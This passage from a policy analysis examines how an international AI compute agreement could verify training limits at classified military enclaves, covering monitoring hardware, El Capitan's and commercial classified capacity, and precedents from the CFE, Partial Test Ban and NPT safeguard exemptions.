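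Someone still has to examine the data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates this job from collecting the evidence and has it done on air-gapped computers, which have no outside connection. The examiners would look only at random samples of the records. For an enclave, the examination could take place inside the fence, and the host could read each result before it left.

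The table applies the six RAND layers to a classified site. The middle column is an assessment based on how each layer works, and the last column draws on Baker and colleagues.

| Layer | Use in an enclave | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Possible if the army trusts the chip's designer | Needs thoroughly vetted designs, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Possible if both sides vet the taps | No proven way to confirm from traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work |
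| Power and other sensors | Easier to accept, since they don't read the data | Still needs a trusted cluster, tamper-proof enclosures and tests for faked records |
| Whistleblowers | Requires a legal way to report a violation | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Possible with very narrow questions | Depends on whether staff can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Needs no permission | Effectiveness is unclear |

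The verification layers that need the least new technology are probably weakest in an enclave, where cleared staff are unlikely to talk. A treaty could require each state to let staff report restricted training to one designated office without disclosing anything else. Baker and colleagues also envisage whistleblowing that is narrow and non-public. But an engineer would have to trust that office a great deal to risk prison, so checks on enclaves would depend more on devices than checks on companies do.

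### Plan A's audited data centers

Under AI Futures Project's Plan A, the US and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They would then move nearly all of these chips to licensed data centers, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites". Each country could send auditors to the other's whitesites to install monitoring equipment and check that nobody had tampered with it. Taken literally, a plan that covers all new and existing chips includes those of the army and the intelligence agencies.

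80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which data centers that train frontier models would publish their activity, including their architectures and training methods, while those that serve customers would stay private. If the same rule applied to armed forces, a defense ministry could keep its use of AI fairly private as long as it only ran existing models. It would have to publish its methods if it trained a frontier model, which would give it a strong reason to leave such training to others.

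The planners have not settled what military work the deal should permit. AI Futures Project lists as a question for further research whether the US and China should agree to limit AI superweapons. If they do, a state could gain an advantage by developing such weapons secretly, but if they don't, the two countries might start a catastrophic arms race. If the deal allowed work on AI weapons, auditors at a military whitesite would have to distinguish that work from forbidden training, and might learn about the weapons in the process.

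Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of AI leaves several questions unresolved, including who inspects military-linked infrastructure. He also argues that the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Better monitoring equipment would not settle either dispute. It could only make inspection easier to accept for a government that already wanted a deal.

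### Proving only that an enclave does not train

An army might accept a narrower check that shows its chips run existing models but do not train new ones. The auditor would not need to see officers' questions or the model's answers. The most developed idea is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate, so that they can exchange text but not the large weight updates that training requires. This limit could also justify a larger cap.

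Suppose a server rack can send at most 10 megabytes a second. That is millions of characters of text each second, enough for many users. A full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send, and training normally needs very many updates. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from inference. The method uses only metadata about the traffic, such as its volume, so an intelligence agency should accept it more readily than taps that record the content.

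The limit is weakest against training that needs less communication. If engineers could compress each update a hundredfold, sending it would take about 17 minutes instead of 28 hours. They could also let each rack work alone for longer between updates. The limit would therefore have to become stricter as training methods improved, and would eventually slow lawful use.

Several groups have started to build the equipment. According to MIRI, the hardware firm Amodo has prototyped communication limits for individual server trays, and both Amodo and a group called Ulyssean have prototyped network taps. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack like this typically holds a few dozen chips, while an enclave might hold thousands.

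Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that demonstrations should begin with equipment that restricts an existing cluster to inference. He also describes problems that a small prototype may not reveal. Splitting the light in an optical cable to copy its data weakens the signal, which may then need amplification, and manufacturers would have to mass-produce secure taps for very fast connections. AI Futures Project says parts of the inference-only work are under way but more remains to be done.

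Even a perfect proof of inference would leave some ways to cheat. An enclave could run a forbidden model that the state had trained at a hidden site. It could also use a permitted model to produce millions of worked examples and send them to the hidden site as training data. Checking that the enclave runs only approved models would catch the forbidden model, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists this check as a possible use of its design. The worked examples would be harder to stop because they are ordinary text and may look like any other output.

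The restriction would also prevent some legitimate work. An agency could not train a model further on its own secret files in an inference-only enclave. It would have to bring its most sensitive data to a separate, more closely monitored training cluster.

### Leaks, backdoors and shutdowns

A rival that helps to build monitoring equipment could use it to steal secrets or disable an army's computers. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip to provide verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. They warn that a subtle flaw in the design might give one country hidden access. They mention, as a precedent, speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

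Rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if they can't cooperate that closely, each side could make its own version and all data could pass through both. The device would lock if the two versions disagreed. This should prevent either side from secretly approving a forbidden run. But it may work poorly for an army, since a rival could program its version to disagree on the first day of a war. Monitoring devices that only record, and cannot stop a chip, would avoid that danger but would make enforcement weaker.

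Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That is useful against a state that must compromise many chips to run a large forbidden project. But stealing a model may require only one compromised device, which the same sample would catch 0.1% of the time. Sampling therefore protects the treaty better than it protects an army's secrets. Their proposal to assign devices to customers at random would help the army more, because a saboteur couldn't predict which devices the army would receive.

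They discuss sensitive facilities and weapons separately from civilian chips, and argue that comprehensive checks on AI chips could support targeted checks on military systems. If the parties could account for nearly all civilian compute, they would need to ask fewer questions at an enclave. For example, they might need to know only whether it had trained a large model, and could avoid examining its intelligence work.

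Limiting what data can leave the building may reduce the fear of theft. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that, if a host tried to smuggle data past the monitors, a guarded facility could keep the leakage to a few kilobits a second for less than 1% of the cluster's cost. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years. The estimate comes from a three-week study, so it justifies running a test but shouldn't be treated as an established result.

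An intelligence agency would need a stricter standard than that. A rate of 5 kilobits a second adds up to 54 megabytes a day, or about 27,000 pages of plain text. A rate too slow for stealing a model could still expose the names of every agent in a network. The agency could reasonably insist that the monitoring equipment have no outside connection and that its own staff carry each result out of the facility. A daily "pass" or "fail" could hide very little stolen information.

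### Whether the checks would be ready

Even with good equipment, a government might sign the agreement and then claim that its secrecy laws bar inspectors. This risk is serious because existing AI law tends to exclude defence. The treaty could require states to change those laws before it took effect, so that refusing inspectors entry would be an obvious breach. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that an agreement may need verification strong enough to withstand a determined cheater, especially without a military exemption. Weak checks could be worse than an open exemption if they led a government to stop worrying about its rival's enclaves.

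Estimates of when strong checks will be ready vary a good deal.

| Source | What must be ready | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | Monitoring technology for Plan A's whitesites | One to two years |
| Harack and colleagues | Verification of rules on data center computation | Not possible now, possible after five years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Chip features, taps and sensors | Cheaters can probably get round them until research advances substantially |
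| Aarne and Petrie | A trusted system of guarantee processors | A basic version relatively quickly, high assurance with enough time |

The shortest estimate is for having the technology ready, which is easier than showing that it works against a major power's intelligence services. The five-year estimate is more relevant to enclaves because Harack and colleagues assumed secret military use from the start. It also depends on serious effort, which has hardly begun. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that builds test software for Plan A, Amodo graded the 17 engineering tasks its approach needs and found only four active, six not started and seven not on track. Another task, wiping the chips' memory, was uncertain. That makes 18 tasks, so one of the reported counts must be slightly off. Amodo could benefit from funding for the missing work, but a developer with an interest in the technology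 has little reason to invent delays.

Public money could shorten the wait. In 2026 the US think tank IFP recommended building a fully verifiable data center and starting research programs at DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It also wanted intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without a rival's cooperation. Armies could learn a lot from a test center filled with harmless data, where their own specialists could try to steal information through the monitoring equipment.

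If governments signed an agreement before the equipment for technical checks was ready, they could still apply its training limits to enclaves immediately and phase in the checks later. Until then, they would have to rely on chip inventories, intelligence and occasional whistleblowers. A state might be almost as likely to get away with a secret training run as it would be under a capped exemption. But if the run leaked, the state could not defend itself by saying that the other parties had agreed not to ask about its enclaves.

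## Whether today's classified computers could hold a frontier training run

How soon an agreement would need checks inside classified enclaves depends on what the chips already there can do. If those chips could only run finished models, negotiators might safely exempt them for a few years. The public evidence is best for the United States, whose armed forces mostly ran commercial models on classified networks in 2026. But the Pentagon also plans to train models on secret data, and at least one classified computer is large enough, on paper, for a training run as big as the largest that outsiders have estimated.

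### From running models to training them

In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* attributes this to MIT Technology Review, which cited a US defense official. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents, but this did not change their weights. Under the plan, the companies would train a copy of an existing model on secret material in an accredited data center, after a trial on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. This would be fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on specialised data, rather than training from scratch. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* gives a similar account but relies on the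 same MIT Technology Review story, so it is not independent confirmation.

Fine-tuning can still be large enough for an agreement to restrict it. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). If an agency fine-tuned a model with 70 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, something like 150 million pages of text, the run would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed could finish it in about thirty hours. MIRI's draft would require monitoring for a run of that size but would not forbid it.

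The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements were about inference. It first announced deals with seven companies (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*), then added Oracle as the eighth. According to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, the deals are meant to deploy frontier AI on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which carry secret and more highly classified data, to help staff combine information and make decisions. Some of the eight companies sell chips or cloud computing, so the deals may also bring in hardware that could later train models.

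It is less clear where September's "military-tuned" models run and how they were made. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, connects them with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the version of ChatGPT added there in August had approval for unclassified work. "Tuned" could mean that the companies fine-tuned the models or only that they changed the instructions and settings. Neither account suggests that the models were trained from scratch. Vincent also reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to competitors' models, which is consistent with buying finished products.

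As of early December 2026, no public report seems to confirm that training on classified data has begun. On 27 October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, ordered a study of how to bring commercial AI, cloud services and computing resources onto classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, the study had to start by 26 November and may take twelve months. It will examine what buildings and computers vendors need and how vendors would access customers' data. A large training program would have to settle the same questions, so the March plan is probably still at an early stage, although a secret program could be further along.

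### What El Capitan could do on paper

El Capitan belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in California, and is unusually well documented in public for a classified machine. The laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 AMD MI300A accelerators in its Secure Computing Facility. Each performs about 980 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, almost the same as an H100. As a cross-check, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put El Capitan at 22% of the performance of Colossus, xAI's first large data center, which would be about 44,000 H100-equivalents if Colossus had about 200,000 at the time.

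El Capitan could perform about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, according to the formula used earlier for capacity caps. The laboratory's headline figure of 2.79 exaflops would give only a sixteenth of that, because it measures the slower 64-bit arithmetic that physical simulations need.

Getting 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP out of El Capitan would be difficult. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) describes the machine's mission as maintaining the ageing nuclear stockpile and developing the W87-1 and W93 warheads, and a year-long training run on every chip would halt that work. The laboratory designed the machine for simulation, and its AMD chips combine an ordinary processor and an AI accelerator. Engineers would have to adapt the leading AI companies' training software to these chips, because most of it was written for chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon. If they reached only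 20% utilisation, a year's output would fall to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

The network could slow training further, because chips must wait for one another's updates. El Capitan's Slingshot links run at 200 gigabits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s MI300 APUs Power Exascale 'El Capitan' Supercomputer*, while clusters of H100s commonly give each chip 400. Memory is less of a problem, since each MI300A has 128 gigabytes, more than an H100.

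A laboratory starting from scratch would also need computing power for research. Epoch AI finds that final training runs take only a small fraction of the compute that developers use for research and development. One of its estimates for the Chinese company MiniMax is about 12%. At that share, a final run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would bring the total to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take El Capitan more than seven years. A state that copied published methods could avoid much of the research.

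These obstacles matter much less for smaller runs. Livermore's plans in 2024 already included AI assistants trained on classified data, so some training is part of El Capitan's official work. A tenth of the machine's time over a year would provide about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 56 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP that MIRI has proposed. If it ran nothing else, El Capitan could reach that limit in less than sixteen hours, and a busy laboratory might not notice the lost time.

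### The moving frontier

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure is uncertain because it depends on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague". As of 18 November 2026, Epoch AI had not announced a larger run in *Data Insights*, its running list of short analyses.

The lack of newer estimates probably reflects secrecy more than a halt in growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training data size or training time for several of their largest models. The average score on an index of developer transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on compute. The older estimates can also be largely guesswork. Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 but marks the number "Speculative" because it inferred the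 number partly from the likely size of related models.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 would be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The actual figure could be lower, because companies may have put their new chips into research or inference instead. The table shows how long El Capitan would need for runs of different sizes if it did nothing else and reached 40% utilisation.

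| Training run (FLOP) | Point of comparison | Time on El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's proposed ban | 16 hours |
| 10^25 | Wasil and colleagues' rough figure for the top systems of 2024 | 7 days |
| 10^26 | First passed by Grok-3, in February 2025 | 66 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 11 months |
| 5 × 10^27 | Late 2026, if the trend continued | 9 years |

The fourth run is at the limit of what is practical, because Epoch AI thinks that training for more than about nine months is usually inefficient. El Capitan could do 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP in nine months. The third run is much easier, and Epoch AI projects that companies will have released about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

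Companies also have far more chips than El Capitan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used the least of the five leading developers, about 615,000, which is fourteen times El Capitan's capacity. The gap between single machines has also widened. El Capitan had 22% of the performance of the first Colossus in early 2025, but it has only 4% of the capacity that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives for Colossus's successor in August 2026.

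This supports part of the case for leaving classified compute out of an agreement. El Capitan could not keep pace with the leading companies, so an agreement meant only to prevent a military project from overtaking them can probably leave it out for now. An absolute limit on training would have to cover it, unless the limit were well above 10^26 FLOP.

### Amazon's government data centers

El Capitan is a poor guide to total classified capacity because cloud companies also run classified data centers and do not publish their chip counts. Amazon has operated a cloud for Top Secret work since 2014 and one for Secret work since 2017. The reported chip shortage at US intelligence agencies in 2026 suggests, though only indirectly, that these clouds had few AI chips to spare.

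On 24 November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities*, 2025), Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government customers, with construction to begin in 2026. The capacity will be spread across its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work. Amazon did not say how much each would get. It said customers would have tools for training and customising models, so these data centers are not just for inference.

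Two existing sites show roughly how many chips that much power could run. An Amazon data center at New Carlisle, used by Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts. Colossus 2 has about 1.11 million on 946 megawatts. At those ratios, 1.3 gigawatts would support between 830,000 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A run the size of Grok 4 would need about 40,000 for a year, so it would fit if the classified part were 3% to 5% of the total. Finishing in ninety days would take about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% to 20% of the total.

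The split between classified and unclassified capacity is missing, but the completed project would still give US agencies room for a classified training run of Grok 4's size unless nearly all the new capacity is unclassified. The reported $9 billion package for the intelligence agencies could have a similar effect. Both are spending plans, so they aren't evidence that the chips are already running.

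### Chinese military compute

Public evidence on China is much thinner and comes mostly from civilian machines and trade records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists China's Sunway OceanLight as the first system to pass 100,000 AI chips. But few details are available, and the researchers were unsure whether to count its processors as AI chips, since they mainly do the work of ordinary processors. The chip count is therefore weak evidence of the machine's capacity for AI training, and the entry does not identify the machine as military.

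The chips in the smuggling estimates are better suited to a frontier training run. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, which is consistent with smuggling. The difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Epoch AI believes that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. A defence ministry would need only about 7% of them to match El Capitan's yearly output of training compute.

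None of this establishes that the Chinese armed forces have such a cluster. C4ADS found restricted chips in contracts with buyers tied to the defence industry. The contracts show that these buyers wanted the chips and had a way to get them, but not how many chips reached classified networks. A government negotiating with China should treat China's military computing capacity as unknown. It should not infer that China has nothing like El Capitan because no such machine is publicly known, or assume that most of the smuggled chips went to the armed forces.

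### Reassignment before construction

A state like the United States could break an agreement with a low limit without new buildings, because El Capitan, at Livermore, could do the work between its simulations. A run the size of Grok 4 would be harder, but a government could probably manage it by moving chips into buildings it already has. About 16,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s would equal 40,000 H100s, and at 72 to a rack they would fill some 220 racks. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, they would need about 34 megawatts. That is close to El Capitan's peak of 34.8 megawatts (Lockwood, *El Capitan*), so a hall that can power one large supercomputer could power such a cluster.

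Commercial suppliers are moving into classified buildings. In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos announced plans to install CoreWeave's AI platform in accredited facilities for intelligence and defence agencies. Constantin (2026) writes in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the constraint is "not chips but clearance". In June 2026, Amazon opened a Secret cloud for contractors' classified work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*).

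A government could also rent a section of a large commercial data center, admit only cleared staff and cut the section off from outside networks. The 40,000 H100-equivalents needed for a run like Grok 4 would be less than 4% of Colossus 2. The US Army is offering land on nine bases for commercial data centers with their own power plants, according to Soha's *Bị người dân khắp nơi xua đuổi, các trung tâm dữ liệu*, a Vietnamese report of 2 December. Those sites would be commercial at first, but they would already have guards and fences. Terrill (2026) reported in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that the Justice Department has defended AI data centers as necessary for national security in a Mississippi pollution lawsuit. A government could make the same argument when deciding which buildings to declare exempt.

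Probably only the largest training runs would force a state to build new facilities. Completing a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days would take about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 had in August. Completing it in a year would take 400,000, which a government could get by taking over part of one existing giant site, though the companies using that site would notice. Monitoring new construction could therefore reveal an attempt to build a classified rival to the leading companies, but it would miss many of the smaller runs that a strict agreement forbids.

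## How states have used military exemptions in earlier treaties

No agreement has yet exempted classified compute, but governments have often kept inspectors away from other military activity. Those cases are the closest available evidence on whether states move restricted activity under an exemption, and whether limits on the exemption hold.

### The army divisions that joined the navy

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that 22 states could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. NATO and Warsaw Pact governments signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. The treaty did not cover naval forces, but its counting rules included every land-based weapon in the five categories unless it listed an exception, and it listed none for tanks that belonged to a navy.

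The day before signing, the governments met in Vienna to exchange data about their forces. According to a history of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet data showed that the High Command had reassigned three motor rifle divisions to the navy and moved some equipment to a new coastal defence force. Soviet diplomats argued that naval units were exempt from the treaty's ceilings and inspections. They also claimed that the treaty's exception for internal security covered the armoured vehicles of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated land-based nuclear missiles.

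A US Senate committee report, also hosted by FAS, gives the equipment in dispute:

| Soviet force | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All four | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

The 933 tanks equalled about 7% of the 13,150 that the Soviet Union could keep under the treaty. Some of the 933 may not have come from the army, because the navy already had some infantry.

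The other governments learned of the reassignment from the Soviet declaration within a few weeks. They were already investigating a much larger discrepancy. The Soviet data seemed to be missing 20,000 to 40,000 weapons compared with figures from 1988. Soviet diplomats explained that the army had destroyed, exported or converted some and sent most of the rest beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. By January 1991, US intelligence thought only 2,000 to 3,000 were unaccounted for. The reassigned weapons remained a problem because they were still in Europe.

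In December 1990 the US negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister, Dmitriy Yazov, that Washington would accept his position "over my dead body", according to the history on FAS. Yazov used much the same phrase about giving way himself (Jamestown Foundation, *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*). In February 1991 the White House refused to send the treaty to Congress until Moscow complied (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The Soviet government then offered to count half of the roughly 5,000 disputed weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Offer U.S. 'Half a Loaf' on European Arms Treaty*). In May, President Gorbachev sent the chief of the General Staff to Washington with orders not to come home without a solution.

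The 22 signatories settled the dispute in Vienna on 14 June 1991. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an official US document, explains the terms. The naval units could keep up to the amount of equipment they had held in November 1990, and the Soviet Union would remove 3,738 other weapons to compensate. The rocket forces could keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the ceilings, but no tanks or artillery. Other states could request challenge inspections of the naval units. The Soviet Union reserved the right to refuse in exceptional cases, but accepted that systematic refusal would break its promise.

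The most important term closed the loophole for the future by counting all land-based equipment in the treaty's categories "irrespective of assignment" unless a text specifically exempted it. A compute agreement needs the same rule. Otherwise, a government could transfer a civilian laboratory to its defence ministry and claim that the laboratory's chips were now exempt.

Hansard (1991) records the British government assuring Parliament that the Soviet Union would now comply in practice. But Moscow never formally gave up its interpretation of the treaty, and the Senate committee would have preferred to make Moscow give it up. The settlement also let the Soviet Union withdraw 1,492 of the weapons beyond the Urals and destroy the same number there, where the treaty gave no one the right to inspect.

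The other signatories got most of what they wanted because they had not yet ratified the CFE Treaty and could refuse to bring it into force. Parties to a compute agreement already in force would have to threaten to suspend or leave it. Delay would also matter more, because the CFE dispute lasted almost seven months, and in that time an enclave with 40,000 H100s could perform nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

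The case also fits the earlier distinction between a deliberate breach and drift, though not neatly. A head of government can sign an agreement in good faith while a ministry looks for ways around it. The Soviet General Staff strongly opposed counting the naval weapons. In October 1990 the Soviet negotiator had told colleagues to expect about 1,600 inspectable units and sites, but the November data listed fewer than 1,000. Most of the drop came from moving equipment eastward, and the negotiator may not have known what the army was doing.

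### The rush across the Urals

The Soviet armed forces moved far more equipment out of the area the treaty covered than into the navy. By their own count, they sent 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces beyond the Urals between about January 1989 and the signing, more than fifteen times the number in the naval units. This was lawful and spared much of the equipment from destruction.

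Some of this movement had reasons other than evasion. Gorbachev had announced unilateral withdrawals in December 1988, before most of it took place, and the army lacked room to store everything it was bringing back from Eastern Europe. The figure therefore shows how much a government can move through a gap in a treaty when it has several reasons to do so. AI training could similarly drift into classified computers for several reasons at once.

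The other signatories noticed the movement but could not work out exactly what had been moved. The Senate committee reports that the United States found it hard to track individual weapons as they left the zone. Intelligence officials were reasonably confident that the Soviet Union had failed to declare about 800 pieces of ground equipment. Other observers suggested a figure as high as 18,000, but the committee thought nobody would ever be able to confirm it. Chips would probably be harder to track, since they are much smaller than tanks and the United States was already using the best satellites available.

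In June 1991 Moscow made a political pledge, not a legally binding one, to destroy 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals, about a quarter of the number it had moved there, and to leave evidence that satellites could see. For compute, the obvious precaution is to set the baseline well before the signing, because a cap based on what enclaves hold on the day of signing would reward a government for filling them during the talks.

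### Nuclear tests go underground

In the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed lawful, largely because the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. Governments would give the same reason for excluding classified compute, although the 1963 exclusion applied to a place rather than a branch of government.

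The table sums yearly figures for the three countries from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which uses data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Period | Atmospheric or underwater, all three | Underground, US | Underground, Soviet Union | Underground, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1962 | 453 | 89 | 2 | 2 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
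| 1964–1992 | 0 | 683 | 494 | 22 |

These countries conducted about two-thirds of all their nuclear tests after they signed the treaty. The Soviet figures are the best evidence that the treaty redirected testing. Before signing, the Soviet Union had exploded 219 devices in the atmosphere or under water and two underground. Afterward, it conducted 494 underground tests. The American figures are less clear evidence because the United States was moving underground before the treaty required it. It had already carried out 57 underground tests in 1962, and it averaged about 46 a year from 1964 to 1968.

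Nobody had to discover the shift to underground nuclear testing, because the tests were lawful and seismic sensors could detect many of them. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom complied very well with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France and China, which did not join, exploded another 69 devices in the atmosphere.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout by moving nuclear tests underground, although the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that many underground explosions also released radioactive material into the air. Testing underground contained much of a bomb's harm, but a model trained in a classified enclave is just as dangerous as one trained elsewhere. The treaty also did little to stop weapons development, so it is a warning against fully exempting classified computers from a compute agreement meant to limit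 what states can develop.

Later US-Soviet treaties limited the size of underground nuclear explosions, and Baker reports no clear violations. These limits resemble a cap on classified computing capacity, because both restrict the size of a lawful but secret activity. They were easier to check than a cap would be, because other countries can measure an explosion's seismic waves from a distance, and a training run produces no signal as distinctive.

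The gap also lasted a long time. Negotiators did not complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, 33 years after the partial ban, and it has never entered into force. Baker finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one, which is some reason to start with an incomplete agreement, but the history of testing suggests that the parties should not count on closing the gap soon.

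### Submarine fuel outside normal inspection

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA verify that their nuclear material is not used in bombs. Paragraph 14 of the agency's standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) lets them withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty permits, mainly fuel for naval reactors. The state must promise not to make explosives from the material, agree with the IAEA on when safeguards will stop, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

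The paragraph protects military secrecy quite strongly. The IAEA must agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it gets no classified knowledge of the military activity and has no right to approve it. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023) adds that the agency's director general may, but need not, consult its Board of Governors.

No country had completed such an arrangement by late November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. The provision has existed since the early 1970s, so states do not always use an exemption soon after it becomes available. This does not show that states were complying with the provision's conditions, since nobody has tested them. Philippe (2014) notes that experts had worried about the provision for more than 25 years, and that by then their main concerns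 were Brazil and Iran.

Rauf (2026) argues in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine* that Australia, Brazil and South Korea will exploit critical weaknesses in the non-proliferation system by acquiring nuclear submarines. The three programs will involve thousands of kilograms of uranium, some of it weapons-grade. InDepthNews describes the main risk as a loss of "continuity of knowledge", meaning that once fuel leaves normal inspection, the International Atomic Energy Agency can no longer follow it from one use to the next.

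Brazil has been negotiating the longest. Its equivalent of paragraph 14 is Article 13 of an agreement with Argentina, their joint nuclear agency and the IAEA. A Brazilian paper published by the UN stresses that both agencies safeguard all the country's nuclear material. IAEA (2023) reports that technical talks on the special procedures began in May 2022. According to IAEA (2024), the IAEA later adapted its proposal to protect sensitive information while still giving assurance that no one was diverting fuel from the submarines or their prototype reactor. The talks were still going on in November 2026.

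Australia is negotiating an arrangement with the IAEA for the submarines it will acquire under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. China disputes how the partners are applying the exemption and held a workshop on the issue. IAEA's *Chair's Summary* (2025) contains the workshop's conclusions. The partners replied in FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) that the agency may negotiate directly and confidentially with Australia, and that the result will go to the IAEA Board for "appropriate action".

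The same argument now involves South Korea, which formally notified the IAEA in September that it wanted to begin talks on submarine safeguards (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). They held their first technical consultation on 8 October. At the Board meeting on 18 November, China's ambassador said that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor the submarine fuel. The US State Department answered that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. South Korea and the IAEA plan to continue talks next year.

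When governments agree to settle the details of an exemption later, they can end up arguing for years over what to disclose and who decides. A compute agreement could avoid much of this by specifying the declaration, the cap and the procedure for challenges before anyone claims an exemption.

The South Korean case also shows the value of controlling supply. South Korea plans to import uranium enriched to no more than 20%, and a foreign ministry official said that the United States would not provide it if the IAEA talks went badly. Chip suppliers could similarly refuse to deliver to an enclave until its government had agreed on how to account for the chips. This would pressure a state that imports its chips, but would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of them, or on China if it had its own chip factories.

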